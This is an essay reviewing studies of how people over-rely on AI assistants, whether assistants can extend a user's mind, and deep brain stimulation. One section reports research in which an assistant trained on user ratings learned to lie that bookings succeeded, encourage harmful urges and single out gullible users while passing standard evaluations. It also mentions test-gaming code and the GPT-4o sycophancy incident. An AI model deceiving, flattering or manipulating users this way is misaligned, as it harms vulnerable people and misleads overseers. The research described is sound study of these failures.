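Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a chatbot that was right or wrong at random, without telling them which. Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, or ignore it. When they asked about the problem, hidden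 instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first study, 238 people had the chatbot and consulted it on just over half the problems, while 121 worked without it. Those with the chatbot followed 92.7% of the right answers it gave them and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for people without it. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

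Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates a limited task, such as a sum, but stays in control of the reasoning. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, they rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong.

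This measure probably overstates the harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. In the first study, on problems where the chatbot was wrong, people who had it scored 14.3 percentage points lower than people who did not, and they consulted it on 52.8% of those problems. If it had no effect on the problems where they did not consult it, they got about 27 fewer answers right for every 100 times they consulted it. They followed its wrong answers about 80 times in 100, so it caused roughly a third of these errors, and they would probably have made the rest anyway.

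In the second study, a 30-second limit on each problem did not make people follow wrong answers noticeably more often. But when they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one less often.

The third study tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

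| Problems solved correctly | First study | Third study, no reward or feedback | Third study, reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The last two rows include problems on which participants did not ask the chatbot. In the third study, the no-chatbot figure comes from one problem per person. Even with reward and feedback, participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. They were about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so a user who checks only the answers she feels unsure about would miss many of its errors.

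Accepting answers without checking can still be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. Based on the third study's figures for people who got no reward or feedback, a chatbot that was right more than about 31% of the time would have raised their scores. One right 95% of the time would have raised them from 42% to about 67%, if people had used it in the same way. So a low rate of checking is a poor measure of carelessness. It is more worrying if people accept a bad assistant's answers as readily as a good one's.

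### Telling a good assistant from a bad one

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as effectively as it could, even if the answer was false. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

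In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The advisor argued for the wrong answer. Half the groups learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Students who gave up their correct answer | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
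| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated an advisor that was always wrong as making more mistakes than one that was always right, but they followed both equally often. They may have noticed a problem without acting on it.

Students learned from feedback how far to trust the advisor, but not how to judge a particular answer. Two thirds of those who had seen it be right four times then gave up something they knew when it disagreed. The same could happen with a real assistant that is nearly always right, because its good record makes its rare errors more convincing.

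These rates probably exaggerate what happens with an ordinary assistant, which isn't told to win an argument. The students also had little at stake.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the effect of stakes when people get no feedback. Their 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the first study, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the second, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

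Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this reliance can't count as sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found AI reliable on other subjects has some reason to think its answer is better than none. The more troubling result is that the feeling of not knowing almost disappeared among people with AI, even when they knew nothing about the film. That feeling is what prompts Inga to look up the museum's closing time.

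In a later study, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among those with access to AI, the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 8%, and the share answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%. They also asked the AI for help less often. The money made people slightly more careful, but not having AI had a much larger effect. So the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study may have mattered more than the reward, though the tasks were too different to be sure.

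### Reports from students and professionals

All of these experiments lasted a single session with an assistant that participants had not used before. Otto, by contrast, trusts his notebook because he wrote it. People who use an AI for months might learn its weaknesses, or they might stop looking for them. Evidence about longer use is weaker because most of it comes from self-reports or from comparisons between people who chose how much to use AI.

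Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates and found that those who used AI more rated their own critical thinking higher. Feedback literacy, the ability to understand, judge and act on what the AI tells them, statistically accounted for most of this association. The students were surveyed only once, so good critical thinkers may have been more willing to use AI in the first place. And because students rated themselves, AI may have raised their opinion of their thinking without improving it, much as it raised confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

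Yan and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which researchers observed how students worked. Students who used ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but they did less to plan and monitor their own work. The researchers called this "metacognitive laziness", and a teacher who marked only the essays would have missed it.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they came to leave decisions to AI. Those who felt unprepared let it decide, and this made them rely on it more. Unfamiliar programming tools, deadlines they couldn't control, and an expectation that they would use AI pushed them towards this. Other students kept making their own decisions, or went back to doing so. These accounts can't show how common either pattern is, but they suggest that whether people leave decisions to AI depends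 on their setting as well as their character. Junior developers in companies often work under the same conditions.

Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study of experienced doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres. It found signs that the doctors' unaided performance declined after they had worked with AI. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the decline.

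### What people can do once the AI is gone

Randomised experiments that take the AI away are a version of the removal test, and they give firmer evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one on reading comprehension. The final sample was 168 people who had solved a preliminary problem, 85 of whom then worked with AI. Nobody had AI for the last three problems. The AI group skipped more of these problems than the control group and solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the control group. The paper also reports similar drops in its earlier experiments on mathematics.

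The group that used AI failed the removal test, since it did worse than similar people who never had AI. But they can hardly have lost a skill within one session. They may have missed the practice the control group got, or become less willing to make an effort once the help was gone. The higher skip rate fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, performance might recover quickly, but the experiment did not follow people long enough to find out.

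*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds a similar problem on a larger scale. Generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained, which calculators and search engines had not done. The paper attributes the decline to cognitive surrender, but that is an inference from the pattern of results. A student who read every AI answer critically might also learn less, because she would solve fewer problems herself.

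What students ask AI for may matter as much as whether they have it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, summarise earlier randomised trials in which students did better with AI but worse once it was gone. They also cite a study in which AI improved learning for students who used it for explanations and long discussions but hampered learning for those who wanted direct answers. If the students chose how to use the AI, motivation could account for some of the difference, because the more motivated ones may have asked for explanations.

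Chen and colleagues object that tests of unaided performance show only the result of learning, not how people think while they use the AI. In their trial, 160 students write essays, half of them with ChatGPT. The trial is designed to measure the students' effort by tracking their pupils and the blood flow in their brains. These measurements would help distinguish a user who thinks hard with the AI from one who copies it, even if their essays are equally good.

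### Designs meant to prompt checking

Wheeler argues for tools that users sometimes notice. To apply this argument, a designer needs to know which interruptions lead users to catch errors.

Making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a common idea, but they can still change their minds for bad reasons. Jones and colleagues' students all committed to an answer and rated their confidence first, yet many gave up correct answers after a conversation that typically lasted about a minute. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so committing first may have helped somewhat. The reasons that Joan writes down before she sees her assistant's list are probably more useful for detecting its influence than for resisting it.

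Another idea is to have the AI justify its answers. Gutoreva and colleagues recommend requiring justification, along with signals of uncertainty and diverse sources. But the evidence on AI-written justifications is discouraging. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained both its right and wrong answers, and people followed most of each. Jones and colleagues found that when an advisor was wrong, 42% of students gave up their correct answers after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare statement of the advisor's answer. An assistant that argued less would therefore have misled fewer of them, but it might also have corrected fewer people who were wrong, and a user who wants to learn needs the explanation.

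A source differs from an explanation because the user can open it and compare it with the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which people received wrong answers to factual questions with or without explanations and sources, and another on nutrition decisions that paired wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing functions, steps that make users think before they accept a suggestion. The experiments mainly measured how often people relied on wrong answers and how good their decisions were. A designer would also need to know how long each extra step takes and whether users would keep it if they could turn it off.

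Shaw and Nave suggest displaying confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty, but they did not test them. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest these could help, because people might have kept their own doubts if the AI had said it didn't know the colour of the uniform. But the researchers note that language models tend not to express uncertainty.

Letting users decide when to ask for advice did not protect them. In Marcoccia and colleagues' last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and without money at stake people declined to answer only 1% of the questions. In the previous study, where they had to ask for the AI's answer, they declined 2%. Warnings have also done little. Jones and colleagues told their students that the advisor might not always be correct, and the warning banner on the agreeable chatbot described earlier barely changed the chatbot's influence.

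The best result so far comes from Shaw and Nave's third study, in which reward and feedback together roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. The feedback came after each problem, so it didn't interrupt people while they used the chatbot. But they still followed more than half of its wrong answers, so even this didn't combine smooth use with effective checking.

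Feedback also works only when someone can quickly establish the right answer. A student's maths software can mark each solution, and a programmer can run tests on code the AI has written. Pharmacy software could check an AI's answer about a drug interaction against a reference database. T15 can compare his implant's output with what he meant to say.

Joan's decision about the hospital job has no such check. She may not know for a year whether she chose well, and by then her family, her manager and her hours may have changed too. An assistant could still make smaller claims that she can test early, such as an estimate of how many evenings she would work in the first month. No one has tested whether this would make her more careful about its larger judgments. Jones and colleagues' study of students suggests that a run of correct small estimates could also make her less likely to question the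 next large one.

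## Can an AI with trained objectives of its own be part of a user's mind?

In several of these experiments, the chatbot gave wrong answers because researchers had secretly instructed it to. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, but its developer has trained it to favor some kinds of answers, and these may not be the ones that help its user. Otto's notebook has had no training, and some writers think this difference keeps an assistant from being part of anyone's mind.

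### Where an assistant's objectives come from

Developers first train a neural network to predict text. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the phrase "Someone opened the", after which the network might have to predict whether "door" or "chair" is more likely. Training compares each guess with the word that actually came next and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Models of the early 2020s learned from hundreds of billions of such examples. The trained network can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given a question, it might continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

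The next step is to make the network answer as an assistant should. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's account of its process, which starts with training on ideal responses written by people. People then rate the network's own answers, and developers use these ratings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In another version, an AI model rates the answers using written rules about good and bad behaviour.

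Gabriel and colleagues note that raters often disagree and that developers often merge their judgments into one. Training then favours answers that suit a typical rater, even if those answers don't follow the user's reasoning.

Developers also train models on tasks that software can check. A model may try many times to repair a program, and training strengthens whatever it did on the attempts that passed the program's tests. The reward doesn't depend on anyone liking the result, which removes one reason for flattery. But a model could pass by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

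A developer's aim can therefore differ from what training rewards, and both can differ from the tendencies the AI acquires. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate this with hate speech. A developer who wants less of it trains a reward model to detect it. Because words for social groups often appear in hateful text, the reward model may penalise the words themselves. The assistant may then learn to write hateful text without those words, so its score improves while the hate speech continues.

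The term "trained objective" covers both the signal that training rewarded and any goal-like tendencies that resulted. It doesn't imply that the model wants anything, or that the developer had good or bad intentions. If a company profits from long conversations and trains its assistant to prolong them, more effective training will make the assistant worse for a user who wants to get to bed. If training accidentally makes an assistant flatter people, the company and its users both have reason to correct it.

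### Training on users' approval

User ratings are an attractive training signal because they are free to the developer and show what particular people like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on such ratings can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that behaved acceptably in nearly all their scenarios. Other models played the users and gave the assistant's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

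In one scenario, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In another scenario, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds.

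The researchers then had nearly all the users in the second scenario reward sensible advice, while the 2% who were gullible or overdependent still rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from the background information it had about them, even when that information did not call them gullible. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were no different from before the training, so an evaluator relying on those tests would have found nothing wrong.

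Two remedies worked poorly. In the scenario about harmful urges, adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had been made, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

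When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. A user who read it might have been reassured, so being able to inspect the model's reasoning in this way would not have protected her.

No real person took part in the experiment, and the researchers call one of their four scenarios unrealistic. They found similar effects in a model with about three times as many parameters, but all the models date from 2024. The results show that training on users' approval can have these effects, but not how often it does in practice. The 2% result makes the lack of realistic users matter less, though, because the problem can arise when only a few people give harmful ratings.

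In 2025 a similar signal caused trouble in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. But the GPT‑4o update it released on 25 April flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

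Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style before its release, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its usual evaluations and small user trials did not detect the problem. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting flattery.

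This account comes from the company. Because several changes coincided, it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. It is also evidence of flattery in general, not of the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced.

Cheng and colleagues still reported flattery in 2026, after that update, though at least one of the models they tested, GPT-4o, is now old. *DelusionEval* found related behaviour in contemporary chatbots. Neither study traced these tendencies to a particular kind of training or was designed to show whether a model singles out susceptible users. An evaluator could test for that by sending the same request from two users whose saved notes differ only in how dependent or sceptical they make the user sound. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own model and found that its advice changed with the description of the user, and an assistant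 with memory has much more of this kind of information about its users.

### The case against extension

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. An assistant arranging dinner might ask what food the user likes, check her calendar, search for restaurants and fill in the booking form. The authors deny that such an assistant is merely part of its user's extended mind, as Otto's notebook is. It can supply modules for memory or planning, but it is also a single agent with enough autonomy to act in ways that its user, its developer or society did not expect. They use "agent" to mean something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some independence in pursuit of a goal. They don't claim that such an agent has beliefs or desires.

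The word "merely" matters here because an assistant could be an agent and still do some of its user's remembering, much as Clark and Chalmers's waiter might hold some of a customer's beliefs. Gabriel and colleagues also say they chose their definition because it is useful for ethical and political discussion, so it can't settle where a mind ends. Their observation about misalignment is still important, because an assistant can take wrong actions, such as booking the wrong restaurant, whereas a notebook can only contain wrong information.

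Hernández-Orallo and Vold require an extension to lack autonomy, yet they accept that a parent can extend a child's thinking and that close friends and couples can extend each other's. All these people have aims of their own. One way to reconcile the two claims is to ask whether the helper's own aims affect the help. A mother who tells her son where his shoes are has many aims, but none of them changes her answer. If she wants him to stay at home and so tells him the shoes are lost, she is no longer serving as his memory.

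The same test applies to a device that makes no plans of its own. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on and doesn't question it when all seems well. They regard such devices as non-autonomous parts of a system that is autonomous as a whole. That description fits an app that only looks for the quickest route. If its developer had instead trained it to send drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, the driver would still be finding her way with it, but some of her turns would serve the shops.

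Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a smart tennis racket that anticipates a player's stroke and adjusts it while she makes it. Nothing interrupts her, so the stroke feels entirely her own, but its purpose now comes from both her and the racket. They think that generative AI likewise adds a second source of purpose to a person's thinking, which makes using it more like thinking with other people than like using a notebook, though not quite the same as either.

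A device that serves purposes besides its user's isn't necessarily bad for the user, but Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, describe some that are. They call an aid hostile if it changes the demands of a mental task in a way that harms the person doing the task and benefits someone else who helped design or place the aid. A badly designed calendar isn't hostile, because nobody gains from its faults.

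Their main examples come from casinos, where gamblers repeatedly decide whether to stop. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that used a gambler's past play to estimate how much she could lose before she gave up. Shortly before that point, it sent an employee to her with vouchers. Gamblers disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credit directly to the machine.

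Slot machines interfere with a gambler's judgment of the odds. On early mechanical machines, a patient player could learn the odds by watching the reels. In modern ones, a random number generator decides the result and the reels only display it. If each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of which is the jackpot symbol, the chance of a jackpot appears to be one in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). But if the generator picks from 100 numbers for each reel and assigns only one of them to the jackpot, the real chance is one in a million. A player who reasons correctly from what she sees will overestimate her chances by a factor of 125.

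Timms and Spurrett set aside the question of where minds end, and they don't conclude that such machines fall outside the gambler's mind. But they draw on the same reasoning that supports extended cognition. They argue that if a device does a significant part of someone's thinking, a hostile device can manipulate the thinking itself.

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the biologist Rob Brooks come closer to denying that a device serving someone else can be part of its user. According to the broadcaster's summary in RNZ's *Are smartphones extensions of our mind?* (2025), they regard phones as parasites, not extensions of the mind, because phones take their users' time, money and data. But in ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), an announcement from her university, Brown says that phones resemble parasites "at least some of the time". The same phone may keep its user scrolling until midnight and at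 other times help her find her way home.

Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* instead holds that people's minds already extend into phones that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate, and that this is why it matters who owns the phones. The two sides largely agree about what phones do but disagree about whether a device that serves someone else's ends can be part of its user's mind.

### A smoker's craving

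A defender of extension can appeal to parity here. A smoker who has decided to quit still craves cigarettes. Her brain learned the craving from the rewards of smoking, and the craving works against her decision. It may bring excuses to mind, such as that today has been stressful and she can quit tomorrow. We still count the craving as part of her mind. So the fact that an assistant sometimes works against its user doesn't show that it is outside the user's mind.

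Those who think such an AI can be part of a user's mind can also point to distraction. In *Extended mind-wandering*, Fabry and Bruineberg (2022) argue that using a phone for something unrelated to the task at hand shares many features with ordinary mind-wandering. If a daydream during a meeting belongs to the daydreamer's mind, it is hard to exclude her phone just because it distracts her.

The reply works against the claim that whatever thwarts a person is no part of her. But it shows only that an assistant could be part of the mind in the way a craving is. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish whether a tool is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of the agent, which depends on things like whether she is in control. The smoker's craving occurs in her mind, but when she resists it, she treats it as something to manage and not as her own judgment. An assistant that was part of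 her mind in this way would call for the same wariness, not the automatic endorsement that Otto gives his notebook.

The comparison also becomes weaker on closer inspection.

| | Who sets its objective? | Who can change it? | Does it adapt to the person and steer her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | It has none beyond Otto's use of it | Otto | No |
| The smoker's craving | Evolution and her own smoking | The smoker, slowly | Yes, using what she knows |
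| A casino's tracking system | The casino | The casino | Yes, by predicting when she will stop |
| An assistant trained on users' ratings | Its developer, partly through the ratings | Mainly its developer | It can learn to |

An objective's outside origin can't by itself exclude it from a person's mind, because parents, teachers and advertisers shape many of the aims that people regard as their own. Even a smoker's craving has a partly commercial origin, since tobacco companies decide how much nicotine their cigarettes deliver.

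The larger difference is who can change the objective afterwards. The smoker can avoid the bar where she used to smoke, wear a nicotine patch and wait for the craving to fade. The tobacco company can change its next cigarette but can't edit her craving directly. Someone who uses a commercial assistant can correct her notes and give it instructions but can't change what its training rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responded to its users and began to reverse the change three days later, and the company made both decisions.

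Clark and Chalmers imagine a surgeon who could tamper with Inga's brain, but a closer parallel to an AI assistant would be a surgeon who adjusted her memory every few months on behalf of an employer. The philosopher Robert Clowes has proposed that an object counts as part of a person's mind only if that person can police and revise it. A user's saved notes could meet this condition, but the case for the model that interprets them would be much weaker.

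Users could gain more control by running a model on their own computers and refusing updates. The model would still have whatever tendencies its training had produced, but nobody could change them without the user's consent. Few users are likely to do this. Brown and Brooks, in *The six-legged smart phone*, doubt that individual choice can reliably fix the problem with phones either, because technology companies know so much more than their users. They propose legal limits on addictive features and on the collection and sale of personal data.

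Adapting to the user is a less clear difference between the assistant and the craving. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect AI extenders to model their users, because a device that knows someone's weaknesses can compensate for them. So modelling a user is no reason to exclude an assistant from her mind. It becomes a problem when the assistant uses what it has learned about her to get a reaction that training rewards. A craving does something similar, and the excuses it prompts may suit the smoker better than any a stranger could invent. But the smoker's brain learned those excuses from her own experience, and nobody else benefits when they work. The assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned from thousands of simulated conversations which approach won approval from gullible users, and a company that trained a product this way would profit from that approval.

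The parity reply therefore allows that a commercial assistant could be part of its user's mind, but it gives her no reason to trust the assistant as she trusts her memory. As long as someone other than the user controls the assistant's objective, a designer should treat the assistant as a separate party.

### From recall to planning

It may be better to ask this question about each of an assistant's functions than about the assistant as a whole, because a trained objective can influence some functions more than others. The more choices a function leaves to the model, and the harder those choices are for the user to see, the weaker the case for counting that function as part of her mind. The functions of Joan's assistant, which helped her think about the hospital job, differ in both respects.

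| What the assistant does | What it has to choose | How Joan can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a dictated note when she asks for it by date | Almost nothing | She can recognise her own words |
| Picks out notes that bear on the job offer | Which notes to show | She can search the notes herself |
| Shortens a note | What to leave out | She can open the original |
| Recommends a job | How to weigh the reasons | She can compare them with reasons she wrote down earlier |
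| Plans and books her move | Every step along the way | She sees only what it reports, unless it keeps a record |

Small contributions can also be easy to judge. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine someone at a conference who can't find the word to describe a philosopher's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it because it is what he wanted to say. The colleague may have had purposes of his own, but the speaker could tell at once whether the word fitted. A user can judge a word suggested by an AI in the same way.

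Planning is harder to judge. Suppose Joan takes the job and asks the assistant to organise her move. The plan involves ten decisions, such as which removal firm to hire, and each has three options that meet her instructions, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable plans. Suppose also that one company offers an option in every decision. If the assistant chose evenly, it would pick that company a third of the time, or 3.3 times per plan on average. If training had made it pick the company 40% of the time, the average would be four, and every choice would still meet her instructions.

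She couldn't detect this from one plan. After *n* decisions, the average excess is 0.067*n*, while the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is about 0.47√*n*. The excess reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspecting more than chance, only after about 200 decisions, or 20 house moves. An evaluator who can run the assistant thousands of times could find the bias easily, so this check is better left to evaluators than to users.

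Gabriel and colleagues might object that the functions can't be separated in this way, because one agent performs them all. The objection is strong when the same trained model handles both recall and advice. Suppose Joan sounds excited about the hospital job, and training has taught the model that people rate it well when it shares their excitement. It might then leave out her note saying she would never work more than two evenings a week. Every note it showed her would be accurate and in her own words, but the selection would favour the answer she seemed to want.

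A designer could prevent this by leaving the trained model out of recall. An ordinary search would return every note that contains the word "evenings", in order of date, whatever mood Joan was in. Dictated notes found this way come close to Otto's notebook, because no trained objective affects what Joan reads. But the search would miss a note about wanting to be home for dinner, which a language model would probably recognise as relevant. Joan could use both, and check the model's selection against the plain search when a decision matters enough.

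## What do brain stimulators show about devices that change what their user wants?

Joan's assistant can influence her only through what she reads, but a deep brain stimulator acts directly on the brain by passing an electric current through a small part of it. Doctors usually implant one to improve a patient's movement, but it can also change what the patient feels and wants, and their ability to judge. If it changes the patient's wishes, the doctors have to decide whose wishes count.

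### How a stimulator works

Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain and connect them by wires to a battery-powered unit, usually in the chest. Medtronic (2025), which makes stimulators, compares them to pacemakers and says it has treated more than 185,000 people with them since 1987. In Parkinson's disease, the electrodes usually go into the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus, two small structures that help control movement.

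Deep brain stimulation relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but does not cure it. HealthDay's *Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Effective Long Term for Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that among 137 people followed for five years, the average score for movement problems without medication fell from 42.8 to 21.1 after one year, then rose to 27.6 after five.

Doctors also use stimulation for tremor and for dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) reviewed the ethics of using it in psychiatry. At the time, the only recognised psychiatric use was for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in patients whom other treatments had failed. Researchers were also trying it for depression, addiction and anorexia.

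When doctors use deep brain stimulation to treat a movement disorder, a change in the patient's mood is a side effect. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* explains that such effects can be expected because the circuits for movement lie next to circuits for emotion and thought. In OCD, changing the patient's thoughts is the aim, as *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out. A stimulator can therefore change what a patient wants either as the aim of treatment or as a side effect.

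### A target set by a clinician

A conventional stimulator delivers the same current all day, regardless of the patient's state. An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity and adjusts the current in response. Most people with Parkinson's have rhythmic activity in the stimulated region in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second. This activity tends to be strong when they are slow and stiff, and weaker when medicine or stimulation is working.

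*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians set up Medtronic's version. The clinician sets the upper limit at the strongest current that controls the symptoms without troublesome side effects, and the lower limit at the weakest current that still controls them. In the slower of the system's two modes, the clinician then measures the patient's beta activity for 30 seconds at each limit and uses the two averages as thresholds.

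Suppose the activity averages 20 units at the weakest current and 10 at the strongest. When the patient's medicine wears off and the activity climbs above 20, the device gradually raises the current. When the activity drops below 10, the device lowers the current. Between 10 and 20, it leaves the current unchanged. A faster mode has one threshold and can move the current between its limits in a quarter of a second.

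A stimulator that acts to bring a signal back into a range has an objective in a limited sense. But the clinician chose that range for one patient and can read and change its numbers, which nobody can do with an AI assistant's trained objective. The stimulator doesn't take the patient's wishes as input, and her opinion of the result affects it only when she tells the clinician.

Beta activity is also only a stand-in for how well she is moving. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a critical review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), reports that it accounts for about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients. That figure is weaker evidence about changes within one patient, which are what the device tracks. But beta activity is a poor guide to tremor, and electrical signals from the heart or movement can contaminate the recording and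 make the device adjust the current wrongly.

The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports results for 40 of them in the slower mode and 35 in the faster one, with some people trying both. Participants kept diaries of the hours when their symptoms were under control and they had no troublesome involuntary movements. The goal was for at least half of them to lose no more than two such hours a day compared with continuous stimulation. This was achieved by 91% in the slower mode and 79% in the faster one. No serious device problems occurred during about ten months of follow-up.

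The goal was modest, and the researchers chose the two-hour margin only after the fact. Koeglsperger and colleagues also note that the analysis left out about a third of those enrolled, because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their signal was too weak, and that participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation. In the slower mode, 22 people had more good hours than before and 13 had fewer. The average gain was about 1.4 hours a day, but it varied widely. People who receive a stimulator for the first time often gain three to five hours.

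The US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, before the main results appeared in a journal. Medtronic called this the largest launch of brain–computer interface technology ever, counting the more than 40,000 patients who had received stimulators from the compatible product line and might be able to use the adaptive feature, whether or not they did.

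About 45% of the trial's patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that the diaries may not have recorded something patients valued, such as steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control, and they propose using patients' own ratings to help guide the device. This seems sensible for movement, but for a device that can lift mood it would repeat the problem with training assistants on users' approval. A current that made the patient euphoric would also improve her ratings.

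### The man who was manic or bedridden

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a hospital admitted him because stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgment returned, but his movement became so poor that he was bedridden.

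The doctors looked for a setting that would let him move without making him manic, and found none. The later review by Leentjens and colleagues adds that the margin between these two effects had narrowed as his disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a psychiatric ward in a manic state but able to move and largely look after himself. The doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was not affecting his mind, and in that condition he chose the ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

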